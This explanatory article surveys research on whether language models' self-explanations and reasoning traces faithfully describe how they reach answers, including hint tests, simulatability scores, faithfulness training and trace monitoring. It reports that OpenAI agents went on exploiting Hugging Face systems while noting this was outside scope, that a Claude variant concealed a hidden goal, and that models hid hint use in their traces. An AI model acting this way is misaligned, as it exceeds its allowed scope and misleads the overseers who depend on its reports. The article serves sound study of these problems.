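# Industry and open-source efforts to make language models describe the reasoning behind their outputs

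## What it means for a model to explain its reasoning

Large language models are computer programs that generate text, and they power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of writing, so its developers cannot look up the rule behind an answer as they could in ordinary software. AI companies, universities and open-source developers are now trying to get models to describe in plain language how they arrive at their outputs. A chatbot will give such a description to anybody who asks, but it is much harder to find out whether the description is true, as an example from primary-school arithmetic shows.

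### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced what happens inside the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model, when it works out 36 + 59. They built a stand-in for the model from 30 million "features", each of which tends to activate for something a person can recognise, such as a word, a sentiment or a property of a number. They then diagrammed which features activated which others on the way to the answer.

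The diagram for 36 + 59 has two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, using features that respond to a number near 36 and a number near 60 and feed a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other handles only the final digits, using something like a memorised addition table to find that 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, which is near 92 and ends in 5.

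The researchers also asked Claude for the sum in conversation and, when it answered 95, asked how it had got there. Claude described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which is the method schools teach but not the one the researchers had traced. To check whether the model had changed methods for the conversation, they traced the 95 in the chat and found the same features as when the sum was given on its own.

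They attribute the mismatch to the model learning two separate skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, where people carry the 1, but it learned to add through whatever internal adjustments made its answers correct. Nothing in training required its explanations to describe how it actually adds.

Three terms are common in discussions of this gap. An explanation is *faithful* if it matches what actually caused the output, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Claude's account of the sum is very plausible but mostly unfaithful. The final-digit path somewhat resembles adding the ones, but nothing in the traced steps corresponds to carrying. A *confabulation* is a made-up account given as if it were a true report, though the word does not imply lying. Jack Lindsey, who led the study, pointed out in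 Scientific American's *Can a Chatbot be Conscious?* that people may not really know how they do sums in their heads either.

Models sometimes write faithful explanations. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's plain-language companion to the study, describes Claude working out the square root of 0.64 in writing. The researchers found features for the intermediate step, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation, but the researchers' tools showed no evidence of it. Someone who read only Claude's written working would have little basis for telling which explanation was faithful.

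All of this assumes that the researchers' diagram is right. Calling an explanation unfaithful requires *ground truth*, an independently established fact to check it against, and the diagram is only a hypothesis about the real model because the stand-in is an imperfect copy. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes. So they also changed features inside Claude itself. In one test, the model had to complete an academic citation with the year 1995, which it could reach by adding the journal's volume number to the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" feature for a "9 plus 9" feature, the predicted year became 1998. This is good evidence that the feature supplies the last digit, but it can't rule out further mechanisms that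 the diagram misses.

Not every model adds this way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models and found that they represent numbers along a helix, which they appear to manipulate much as one turns the hands of a clock. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes an addition module in one of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B, that works on circular representations of numbers. These may be partly different descriptions of related mechanisms, and none of them looks much like the school method of carrying the 1.

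### The parts of a model

A model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words, fragments of words or single characters. It produces one token, adds it to the text so far, and runs again to produce the next. During each run, the text passes through a stack of *layers*, which are stages of calculation that either process the information at one token's position or move information between positions. The lists of numbers that the layers compute are the model's *activations*. They depend on the text, unlike the model's *parameters* (or weights), which are numbers set during training that then stay the same.

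If a model takes an intermediate step without writing it down, the step has to be somewhere in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered Austin, and features for Texas were active while it computed the answer. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. The experiment therefore showed that an explanation mentioning Texas would have been faithful on that point.

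*Steering* uses the same kind of access to change a model's behavior by adding a chosen pattern to its activations. Anthropic once amplified the pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Concept injection uses steering to test self-reports. Experimenters add the pattern of a known concept to a running model and check whether the model reports it.

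*Fine-tuning* changes a model's parameters by training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Developers can use it to teach a model to explain itself, but the model may learn only to write explanations like those in the examples.

How closely researchers can study a model depends on whether they have access to its parameters. Anthropic does not release Claude's, so outsiders can study little beyond its input and output text. Anyone can download the parameters of an *open-weight model*, such as Llama 3.1 8B, which lets outsiders read its activations, steer it, and repeat other people's reported experiments.

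### Three kinds of account

Suppose a model reads a patient's notes and suggests acid reflux, and the doctor asks why. This example comes from Belinda Li, a researcher at MIT, whose *Introspective Interpretability* (2026) is a useful guide to the explanations the doctor might get.

The doctor could ask the model why it produced an output. The model's answer, in ordinary language, is called a *self-explanation*. The doctor could also read the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text that many models write before their final answer. Some companies publish these traces and others hide them. Both self-explanations and reasoning traces are text that the model writes about itself. They take almost no effort to get and need no special tools, but they aren't guaranteed to be faithful. Claude's story about carrying the 1 is an account of this kind.

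A report that draws on the model's internal state would be more valuable. Suppose the doctor had mentioned reflux in passing, and the remark had swayed the model's diagnosis against the clinical evidence. Li would want the model to report that influence. Here, *introspection* means producing such a report by drawing on the internal state behind the answer. A model that rereads the conversation and guesses that the remark probably had an effect is not introspecting, even if the guess is correct.

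The doctor could also have a separate reader examine the model's activations instead of relying on the model's own account. The reader may be a person with a diagram, as in the addition study, or another program trained to put activations into words. Li calls this approach "extrospective". It avoids errors in the model's account of itself, but a reader that writes fluent sentences can confabulate too. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of interpretability research, cites work showing that a system can pass the standard tests for such readers without access to the internals of the model it is meant to read. Li treats the difference between this approach and introspection as a matter of degree, because the reader may share the model's design or even start out as a copy of it.

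A self-explanation and an introspective report look identical, but only the introspective report relies on *privileged access*, meaning information that a model has about itself and that an outside observer with the same inputs and outputs lacks. The explanation in the addition example didn't require such access, because any other chatbot, shown the problem and the answer, could have written the same paragraph about carrying the 1.

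Researchers have made privileged access measurable by defining it as a comparison. On Li's version, a model has privileged access if it explains itself more accurately than a second model can explain it, given equal resources and all of the first model's inputs and outputs. Without the condition about resources, a model could qualify by running itself many times and describing the pattern in the results, which an outsider could do just as well. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar condition in its definition of introspection, requiring a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with equal or less computation.

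They then tried it on temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Models could reason about their own temperature in ways that resembled introspection. But they were no better at predicting their own setting than another model's, so the apparent self-knowledge did not require access to their own internal states.

Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one in which Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The model did this more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour, which suggests that the first used information beyond those records. The same text calls the results on such privileged access mixed overall. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly concludes that this access is possible for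 certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

A model's explanation can be useful even if it doesn't draw on privileged access. A doctor, for example, benefits from learning that a stray remark swayed the diagnosis, even if an outside observer could have worked that out. Privileged access matters for the narrower question of whether asking the model reveals anything that watching it would not.

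### Who wants explanations, and is there a race?

The laboratories that build the largest models want to audit them. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that he wants interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, to provide something like a brain scan that is likely to reveal whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power. He does not think questioning the model is enough, and in a footnote he compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Anthropic researchers encountered this difficulty when they trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal. The model was reluctant to disclose the goal when they asked directly, but they found features for it using interpretability tools.

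By September 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, every frontier laboratory had a team studying what its own AI is doing. Google DeepMind says it is looking for discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and the model's internal state. Axios also reports that investigators used written reasoning after OpenAI agents attacked the systems of the company Hugging Face in July. One agent had written that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that its peers were doing it, and that it should continue. A model's written reasoning can therefore be very informative, and auditors have good reason to read it, but they can't rely on it.

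Companies also have a commercial reason to offer explanations. Amodei says that the law requires lenders to be able to explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business, and that Anthropic will seek a commercial advantage in industries that especially value explanations. IBM has a similar interest. Its researcher Kush Varshney says in *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, an article by the IBM staff writer Brodsky, that a system able to explain its actions is easier to audit. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also creates a legal right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk AI system played in certain harmful decisions. The right formally applies from 2 August 2026, but it will probably be of little practical use before 2 December 2027, when, on the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, the rules that classify the relevant systems as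 high-risk begin to apply.

University researchers have somewhat different reasons. Li complains that interpretability tools serve experts working on small models, and she wants ordinary users to be able to question a model through the chat window they already use. Song and colleagues, at the University of Texas at Austin and Johns Hopkins University, are trying to settle what should count as introspection. Amodei encourages academics to join in, since much of the work doesn't require a huge computing budget. Open-source developers build tools for inspecting and controlling models that people run themselves, and IBM also contributes to these tools.

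Brodsky's article states that efforts to make AI self-examining "are multiplying across the industry". The claim is believable, but the article is weak evidence for it. It gives no count, its main example from outside IBM is a single Anthropic paper, and the experts it quotes all work for IBM, whose models and consulting services the same page advertises. Some of the tools it lists help people inspect a model rather than help a model examine itself. Axios provides better evidence that the field is growing, at least among the leading laboratories.

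"Race" is a doubtful word if it means companies competing to be first. There is some rivalry, and Amodei tells competitors who dislike Anthropic seeking an advantage to invest more themselves. But he is urging them to do the work, and the groups publish methods that others can use. In the essay, Li thanks Lindsey, of the addition study, for comments on a draft. There is also no agreed test for deciding which group is ahead.

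Amodei uses the word "race" differently, for one "between interpretability and model intelligence", and in that sense it fits. Anthropic's stated goal in 2025 was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Its method at the time took a few hours of human effort to make sense of a prompt only tens of words long. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at the company, wrote that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and that keeping up would take new techniques.

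## Explanations given on request

The simplest way to find out why a chatbot gave an answer is to ask it, as researchers did when Claude described carrying the 1 to add two numbers. Checking the explanation is harder, and researchers disagree about whether existing tests can do it.

### Hints that explanations leave out

The classic evidence against self-explanations comes from *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which Turpin, Michael and colleagues planted a bias in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. The bias changed the models' answers, but the explanations did not mention it. The models wrote their explanations before answering, but the same test works on explanations that a user requests afterwards.

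This design lets researchers check an explanation against a known cause without examining the model's internals. They ask the same question with and without the hint. If the answer changes, the hint caused the change, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint has omitted a real cause.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that newer models increasingly resist such hints. If a hint doesn't change the answer, the model has no influence to disclose, so the test stops producing information about the best models. Models may be moving in that direction, but some are still susceptible. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found many hints that changed the answers of two of Alibaba's open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B.

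They then asked the models to explain their answers. In one set of prompts, the models judged whether a Reddit poster had behaved badly, after being told the user's own opinion. When that opinion changed a model's verdict, the smaller model acknowledged it about 1% of the time and the larger one never did. On multiple-choice questions with hints, such as a professor's supposed view, the rates were 9% for the smaller model and 38% for the larger. So the omission that Turpin and colleagues reported persists in much newer models, although 38% is a real improvement.

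### Predicting the next answer

A hint test covers only the influence that the researcher planted. Mayne and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, several universities and elsewhere, wanted a more general measure of how much an explanation reveals. They reasoned that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. For example, if a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient.

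The test has five steps:

1. The model under study reads a question, such as a short description of a patient. It answers yes or no and explains the answer.
2. The researchers pick a related question from the same dataset, usually one that differs in no more than two details.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original question, the answer and the related question. It predicts how the first model will answer the related question.
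4. The predictor makes the prediction again, this time with the explanation in front of it.
5. The first model answers the related question, and the researchers compare the accuracy of the two sets of predictions.

The gain in accuracy is the basic score. However, a predictor that is nearly always right without help has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room available. They call the result *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

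$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Here Acc is the share of correct predictions, with or without the explanation.

Suppose a predictor gets 70 of 100 predictions right without the explanations and 79 right with them. It has gained 9 points out of a possible 30, so its NSG is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. A second predictor that went from 90 right to 93 would gain only 3 points, but its NSG would also be 30%, because it had only 10 points left to gain. If the first predictor had dropped from 70 to 64 instead, its NSG would be −20%, meaning that the explanations made its predictions worse.

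The choice of related questions matters a great deal. Mayne and colleagues object that earlier methods, which changed one detail at a time, could produce impossible cases. When they tried one such method on their own data, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had reached menopause after forty. Taking the related question from the dataset avoids most such cases.

### How much the explanations helped

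The researchers tested 18 models: six sizes of Qwen 3, four of Google's open-weight Gemma 3, and eight commercial models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Six of the seven datasets asked for a yes-or-no prediction from a short profile, such as whether a patient had diabetes, an employee would soon leave, or somebody in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about self-driving cars with failed brakes. Each dataset contributed 1,000 pairs of questions, and five models served as predictors.

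On average, every model's explanations improved predictors' accuracy, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points (an NSG of 11% to 36.5%). GPT-5.2's explanations raised accuracy from 72.5% to about 82%, removing roughly a third of the errors. Larger models did not always score higher. The smallest Qwen model had the lowest score, but a Gemma model with only 4 billion parameters had the highest, ahead of all the commercial models.

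NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on the diabetes data but only 6% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five predictors get the related question wrong after reading it. Among the ten models for which they report the share of such explanations, it ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for the smallest Qwen. All the commercial models were below 9%. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so some of these explanations may just have failed to correct an error.

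In one dilemma given to GPT-5.2, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to drive straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. Both choices killed the four men, so the stated principle can't have been the whole reason.

The wider data give little evidence that the models were hiding social biases. On the income questions, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble explaining how they used the most relevant facts.

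### Would anyone's explanation do?

The gain could also have come from correcting a bias in the predictors. Without an explanation, they too readily assumed that changing the question would change the answer. One of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. With explanations, the figure fell to 18%. Any sensible-sounding justification of the original answer might have had a similar effect, whether or not it described the model's reasoning.

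Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with the model's own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

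In every model family, a model's own explanations did better than those borrowed from an unrelated model, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. They note that the advantage can't come entirely from models rereading their reasoning traces, because the Gemma models don't write any. But borrowed explanations provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so the predictors could have learned most of what they did from an unrelated model.

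The outside models were also at a disadvantage. Each was explaining its own answer, which happened to match the first model's, and had not studied the first model's behaviour. Li's definition of privileged access requires a comparison with an outsider that has seen all of the first model's inputs and outputs.

Karvonen and colleagues ran a comparison closer to that definition. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same records of about 24,000 cases to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change Qwen's behaviour. Then they did the same for Llama's behaviour. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. This makes privileged access a less convincing explanation for the small advantage in the table, though it doesn't directly refute that advantage, because the experiment used yes-or-no predictions after training.

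If an explanation helps mainly by pointing to the right part of the input, a mechanical method might work as well. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tested this at the University of Vienna with three open-weight models that answered questions about Wikipedia passages. They used a standard technique that altered parts of the passage to find the sentence that most influenced the answer, then filled in a fixed template stating that the model had mainly relied on that sentence. These reports improved a predictor's accuracy by 10 to 17 percentage points, compared with only about 3 to 4.5 points for the models' own after-the-fact explanations. When another language model rewrote the reports in more fluent prose, most of their benefit disappeared.

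Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer did best, at 18 to 24 points, but that result is harder to interpret. In one of the two examples that Hong and Roth print, the model writes in its reasoning that the passage never mentions the office that the follow-up question is about, which nearly reveals the answer.

All of these tests use questions with short, clear-cut answers. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviour in real chat logs. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's inputs were named "max" and "min", and when the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The researchers also trained models to explain this kind of behaviour in their own words. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific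 claims that were often wrong. The positive evidence comes mainly from choices between two answers about structured profiles, so it may not extend much further.

### Can anyone test faithfulness?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), based in Utrecht, Pisa and the Dutch police's AI laboratory, are more sceptical. Their position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, calls self-explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful" and gives three reasons to doubt their faithfulness.

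The most fundamental objection is that a model lacks access to the process that generates its outputs, so it produces an explanation as it does any other text, without separate information about how it reached the answer. The addition example fits this objection, but the general claim is too strong, because a model's layers can draw on what they computed for earlier text. Experiments are needed to show whether the model uses that information to explain itself.

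They also argue that a faithful explanation requires the decision to be separate from the explaining, and that asking for an explanation can change the decision. Users avoid this problem if they wait for the answer before asking why. If the request comes first, the model might choose an answer that is easier to defend. Its explanation could then be perfectly faithful without showing what the model would have answered without the request.

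Their remaining reason is that sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), hallucination and bias can lead a model to write a coherent but misleading rationale. Mayne and colleagues would probably agree, since they found examples. The dispute is over whether anyone can measure how often models write such rationales.

Herrewijnen and colleagues think that the existing methods for testing these explanations are unsuitable. Many of them alter the input, for instance by deleting the words that an explanation cites, and check whether the answer changes. This assumes that the model behaves consistently, but the same prompt can produce different answers, and removing even a comma can change the answer. A model may also answer from what it learned in training rather than from the input, in which case deleting words shows very little. Unnatural or machine-written inputs can also provoke a refusal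 or contain patterns that the model exploits.

They cite the prediction test but don't examine it. In a footnote, they set aside *simulatability*, which the test measures, because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility. This leaves open whether their objection applies to the test.

The complaint about deleted words and artificial inputs mostly doesn't apply to the prediction test. The test deletes nothing, and most of its questions come from real records, although the employee data are synthetic and the researchers generated the driving dilemmas with a program. A model that ignored its input would also do badly on the test, as it should, because its explanations would lead predictors to expect changes in its output that didn't happen.

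Randomness in the models' answers accounts for only part of the shortfall. It is a fairer complaint, because the main experiment took only one answer per question, but Mayne and colleagues also collected many answers to each question for two models and calculated the best NSG a perfect predictor could achieve. This was 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while both models scored about 35%.

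The test is most vulnerable to the effects of wording. The researchers rephrased the opening instructions for one model on three datasets, and its NSG stayed between 26% and 30%. But they did not rephrase the profiles. If writing the same age differently could change a diagnosis, then some of the changes that the test attributes to the patient's details are really caused by phrasing.

In another approach, the model writes the altered input itself. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the model proposes an edit that should change its own answer, and the researchers check whether it does. They also measure the size of the edit, because rewriting the whole input would prove nothing. This removes the predictor but brings back machine-written inputs and the objection to them.

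The prediction test avoids most of the objection because it measures something weaker than faithfulness. Carrying the 1 and Claude's two parallel paths lead to the same sums, so no test of predicted answers could show which method Claude used. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and treat an explanation as a claim about the model's behaviour, not its internal computation.

Herrewijnen and colleagues would prefer to judge explanations by whether they help people make decisions and act on them. A medical model could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis, which the doctor would weigh as an argument before choosing. This is sensible, but explanations would still need to be tested for faithfulness, because the researchers also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

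### Rewarding a model for naming what swayed it

Researchers who can score an explanation can also train a model to give explanations that score higher. They usually do this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. *Self-CTRL* (2026) scores an explanation by how well it helps an outside simulator predict the model's behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses a score based on a version of the hint test.

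Their July 2026 paper illustrates the method with a question about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model is asked whether Jordan wanted to be helpful or to take credit, and it chooses "helpful". The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late". If the model now chooses "take credit", the added word must have caused the switch, because nothing else in the prompt has changed. A faithful explanation of the new answer should therefore mention that word.

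The reward depends on two yes-or-no facts. *Influence* (I) is 1 if the insertion changed the answer and 0 if it did not. *Mention* (M) is 1 if the explanation cites the insertion and 0 if it does not. The reward is then

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model therefore earns the reward by mentioning an inserted word that changed its answer, or by leaving out one that didn't. Without the second condition, it could earn the full reward by mentioning every inserted word. Cheah and colleagues also balanced the data so that half the insertions changed the answer, so always mentioning the word, or never mentioning it, earns only half the possible reward.

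A fixed set of good explanations is a poor target for fine-tuning because the same explanation can be faithful from one model and false from another. The word "secretly" may sway Llama and have no effect on Qwen, so no single set would work for both. Training also changes the model, so an explanation that was true of it at the start may be false by the end. An earlier method, MARIO, rewarded explanations that led an outside judge to the correct answer. Cheah and colleagues argue that this favours persuasive justifications, which may well hide the model's actual biases.

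The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, using either single inserted words or hints such as a teacher's supposed opinion. They measured success by the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether an insertion influenced the answer and whether the model mentioned it. The correlation is 0 when mentions are unrelated to influence and 1 when the two always agree. In an invented example where 50 insertions changed the answer and 50 did not, a model that mentioned 40 of the first group and 10 of the second would score 0.6.

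Both models scored near zero before training. After training on inserted words, Llama scored 0.54 and Qwen 0.40. After training on opinion hints, Llama scored 0.66 and Qwen 0.61. The improvement carried over to datasets the models had not trained on, but it mostly did not carry over from one type of insertion to the other. The exception was Llama, which reached 0.18 on opinion hints after training only on inserted words.

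A separate experiment showed that a model can learn to detect an influence without learning to disclose it. Cheah and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their decision. The models became much better at this, but when asked to explain a decision, they often still wrote that the word had not affected it. They learned to mention the word's influence only when trained with reinforcement learning.

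The paper gives identical scores, to three decimal places, for yes-or-no training and reinforcement learning on opinion hints. That would be a remarkable coincidence for two different tasks, so at least one pair of figures may be a mistake. The inserted-word results don't have this problem.

Cheah and colleagues worked out which insertions changed the answer only once, before training, and kept those labels throughout. Some labels may have gone out of date as the model changed, which is the same problem they raise with fixed example answers. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels rather than from better disclosure. They propose recalculating influence at every training step but have not yet done so.

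Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when the model did not mention the insertion. A shorter explanation is less likely to cite something irrelevant, but it gives a reader less to check.

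## Reasoning traces from OpenAI, DeepSeek and others

A reasoning trace can influence a model's answer, unlike an explanation written afterward, because the model writes the trace first and reads it while producing the answer. At the start of 2025, most models reasoned step by step only when prompted. Within the year, according to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, most new models did so by default. Their developers mainly wanted better results in mathematics, science and coding. The training method they used gives traces some connection to how the model reaches its answers, but it doesn't reward accurate descriptions of that process.

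### How training produces a trace

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, set out its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers took a general-purpose model, gave it a template that asks for reasoning first and an answer second, and trained it on mathematics, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. They gave this first version, R1-Zero, no worked examples to copy. The training repeats four steps:

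1. The model writes 16 outputs for the same question, each with a trace and an answer.
2. A program rewards each output for a correct answer, and separately for putting the trace and the answer in the right places.
3. The program compares each output's reward with the average for the group.
4. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

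The comparison produces a number called the *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for one output, and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the 16 rewards differ. Suppose all 16 outputs follow the template and 4 of them have the right answer. Each correct output then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantage applies to the whole output, so training makes everything in a correct output more likely, including any steps that had no effect on the answer. A trace that misdescribes the model's internal computation gets the same reward as an accurate one if both end in the right answer.

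On a hard problem, some of a model's reasoning probably has to appear in its trace, because writing down an intermediate result lets the model use it in later steps. During R1-Zero's training, its traces grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and its accuracy on a US mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. On an easy problem, a model can do the reasoning in its activations, as Claude did with the step from Dallas to Texas, and the trace may then contain very little of it.

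In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions published a position paper that called reasoning traces a rare but possibly fragile view of how AI agents decide, as Crouse (2025) reported in *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*. The researchers could not tell how many of the useful examples came from models needing to reason in writing and how many from models only tending to. That tendency could disappear as models improve, even if their traces had been informative until then.

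R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek trained the main R1 model on thousands of examples written in a conversational style. It also rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. R1's traces are readable and written in the first person partly because DeepSeek chose that style, so these qualities are little evidence of whether the traces are accurate.

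### Who gets to read the trace

OpenAI introduced o1, the first model of this type, on 12 September 2024. From the start, it hid the raw trace and showed users a model-written summary instead. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI gave user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the trace as its reasons. It argued that monitoring would work only if the model could express its thoughts "in unaltered form", which ruled out training the trace to follow company policy or please users. OpenAI did not want to show the public a trace without that training.

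The same announcement says that OpenAI taught o1 its safety rules and how to reason about them, which is hard to reconcile with leaving the trace unaltered. Hiding the trace also annoyed customers. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison called it frustrating that developers pay for reasoning tokens they can't read.

DeepSeek did the opposite in January 2025 when it released R1's parameters, which let anyone running the model read everything it wrote. The company said it hoped the release would help researchers understand long reasoning traces. It also used R1's reasoning to train several smaller models, which then outperformed their original versions. A company might want to hide its models' traces because a competitor could do the same with any it can read.

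Competition therefore pushed companies both to show their models' reasoning and to hide it. Once people could read a capable model's full reasoning, a short summary seemed less adequate, and in February 2025 OpenAI began to show more detailed summaries for its o3-mini model. Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace visible. But Google and Anthropic both moved to summaries later in 2025. Most leading commercial models now show only summaries, and full traces are mostly limited to open-weight models. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 study that used an automated research system developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found only summaries for all the GPT and Gemini models it tested, and for recent Claude models such as Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

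A summary can add errors of its own. If it leaves out something that influenced the answer, the reader can't tell whether the original trace left it out too. Companies sometimes give selected outsiders more access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could read the traces of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for two days before its release in September 2026, but it couldn't read those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

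### What Claude and R1 left out

While Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces were still visible, Anthropic tested whether they disclosed a known influence. In work it published on 3 April 2025, Anthropic gave Claude and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It added hints of six types:

| Type of hint | What the model saw |
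|---|---|
| Opinion | A user or a supposed Stanford professor favours one option |
| Earlier answer | The conversation makes it look as if the model has already chosen that option |
| Visual pattern | A black square marks the right option in ten examples, then marks one in the real question |
| Metadata | Data attached to the question lists an answer |
| Grader code | A piece of code that appears to mark the test accepts only one option |
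| Unauthorised access | A message tells the model that it has gained access to the system without permission, and gives the answer |

*Reasoning for No Reason* explains that the researchers, like Turpin and colleagues, compared answers with and without the hint and looked for switches to the hinted option. Models sometimes change their answers anyway, so the researchers estimated how many switches would have happened by chance and corrected for them. They then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint.

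When they used a hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time on average and R1 39% of the time. Rates varied by hint, and Claude acknowledged the unauthorised-access message 41% of the time, compared with 19% for R1. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports a lower rate for Claude than for R1 across all potentially harmful prompts, 20% compared with 29%. Unfaithful traces were longer on average than faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

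Anthropic then tried to make reasoning traces more faithful by training an earlier version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, rewarding only correct results. It hoped that a model that relied more on its trace would also disclose more in it. Faithfulness rose at first but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA.

A further experiment rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99% of cases, but in most of the test settings their traces mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time. In Anthropic's example, a question asks which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model argues at length that the answer is fish without mentioning the hint.

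Anthropic acknowledges that its tests were contrived and easy enough for a model to answer without a trace. Harder tasks might force models to write down more of what influences their answers. Other researchers test whether an answer depends on the trace by cutting the trace short, inserting mistakes into it or paraphrasing it, then checking whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work of this kind to argue that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

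### How well the hint results have held up

The 2026 study repeated Anthropic's experiment on 30 models. Anthropic had reported that newer Claude models no longer used such hints enough for the test to work, much as Mayne and colleagues argued about newer models in general. The 2026 results contradict this, because every model tested still followed incorrect hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones.

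R1's 39% is less certain. In the repeat, R1 followed incorrect hints far less often than Anthropic had reported, for reasons the author could not identify, and its traces were scored as much more faithful. Part of the gap in faithfulness came from the choice of judge, the language model that decides whether a trace acknowledges a hint. Claude 3 Opus, a model from the period of the original study, gave a score close to Anthropic's, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same traces considerably more faithful. Nobody had labelled the traces independently, so it isn't clear which judge was right.

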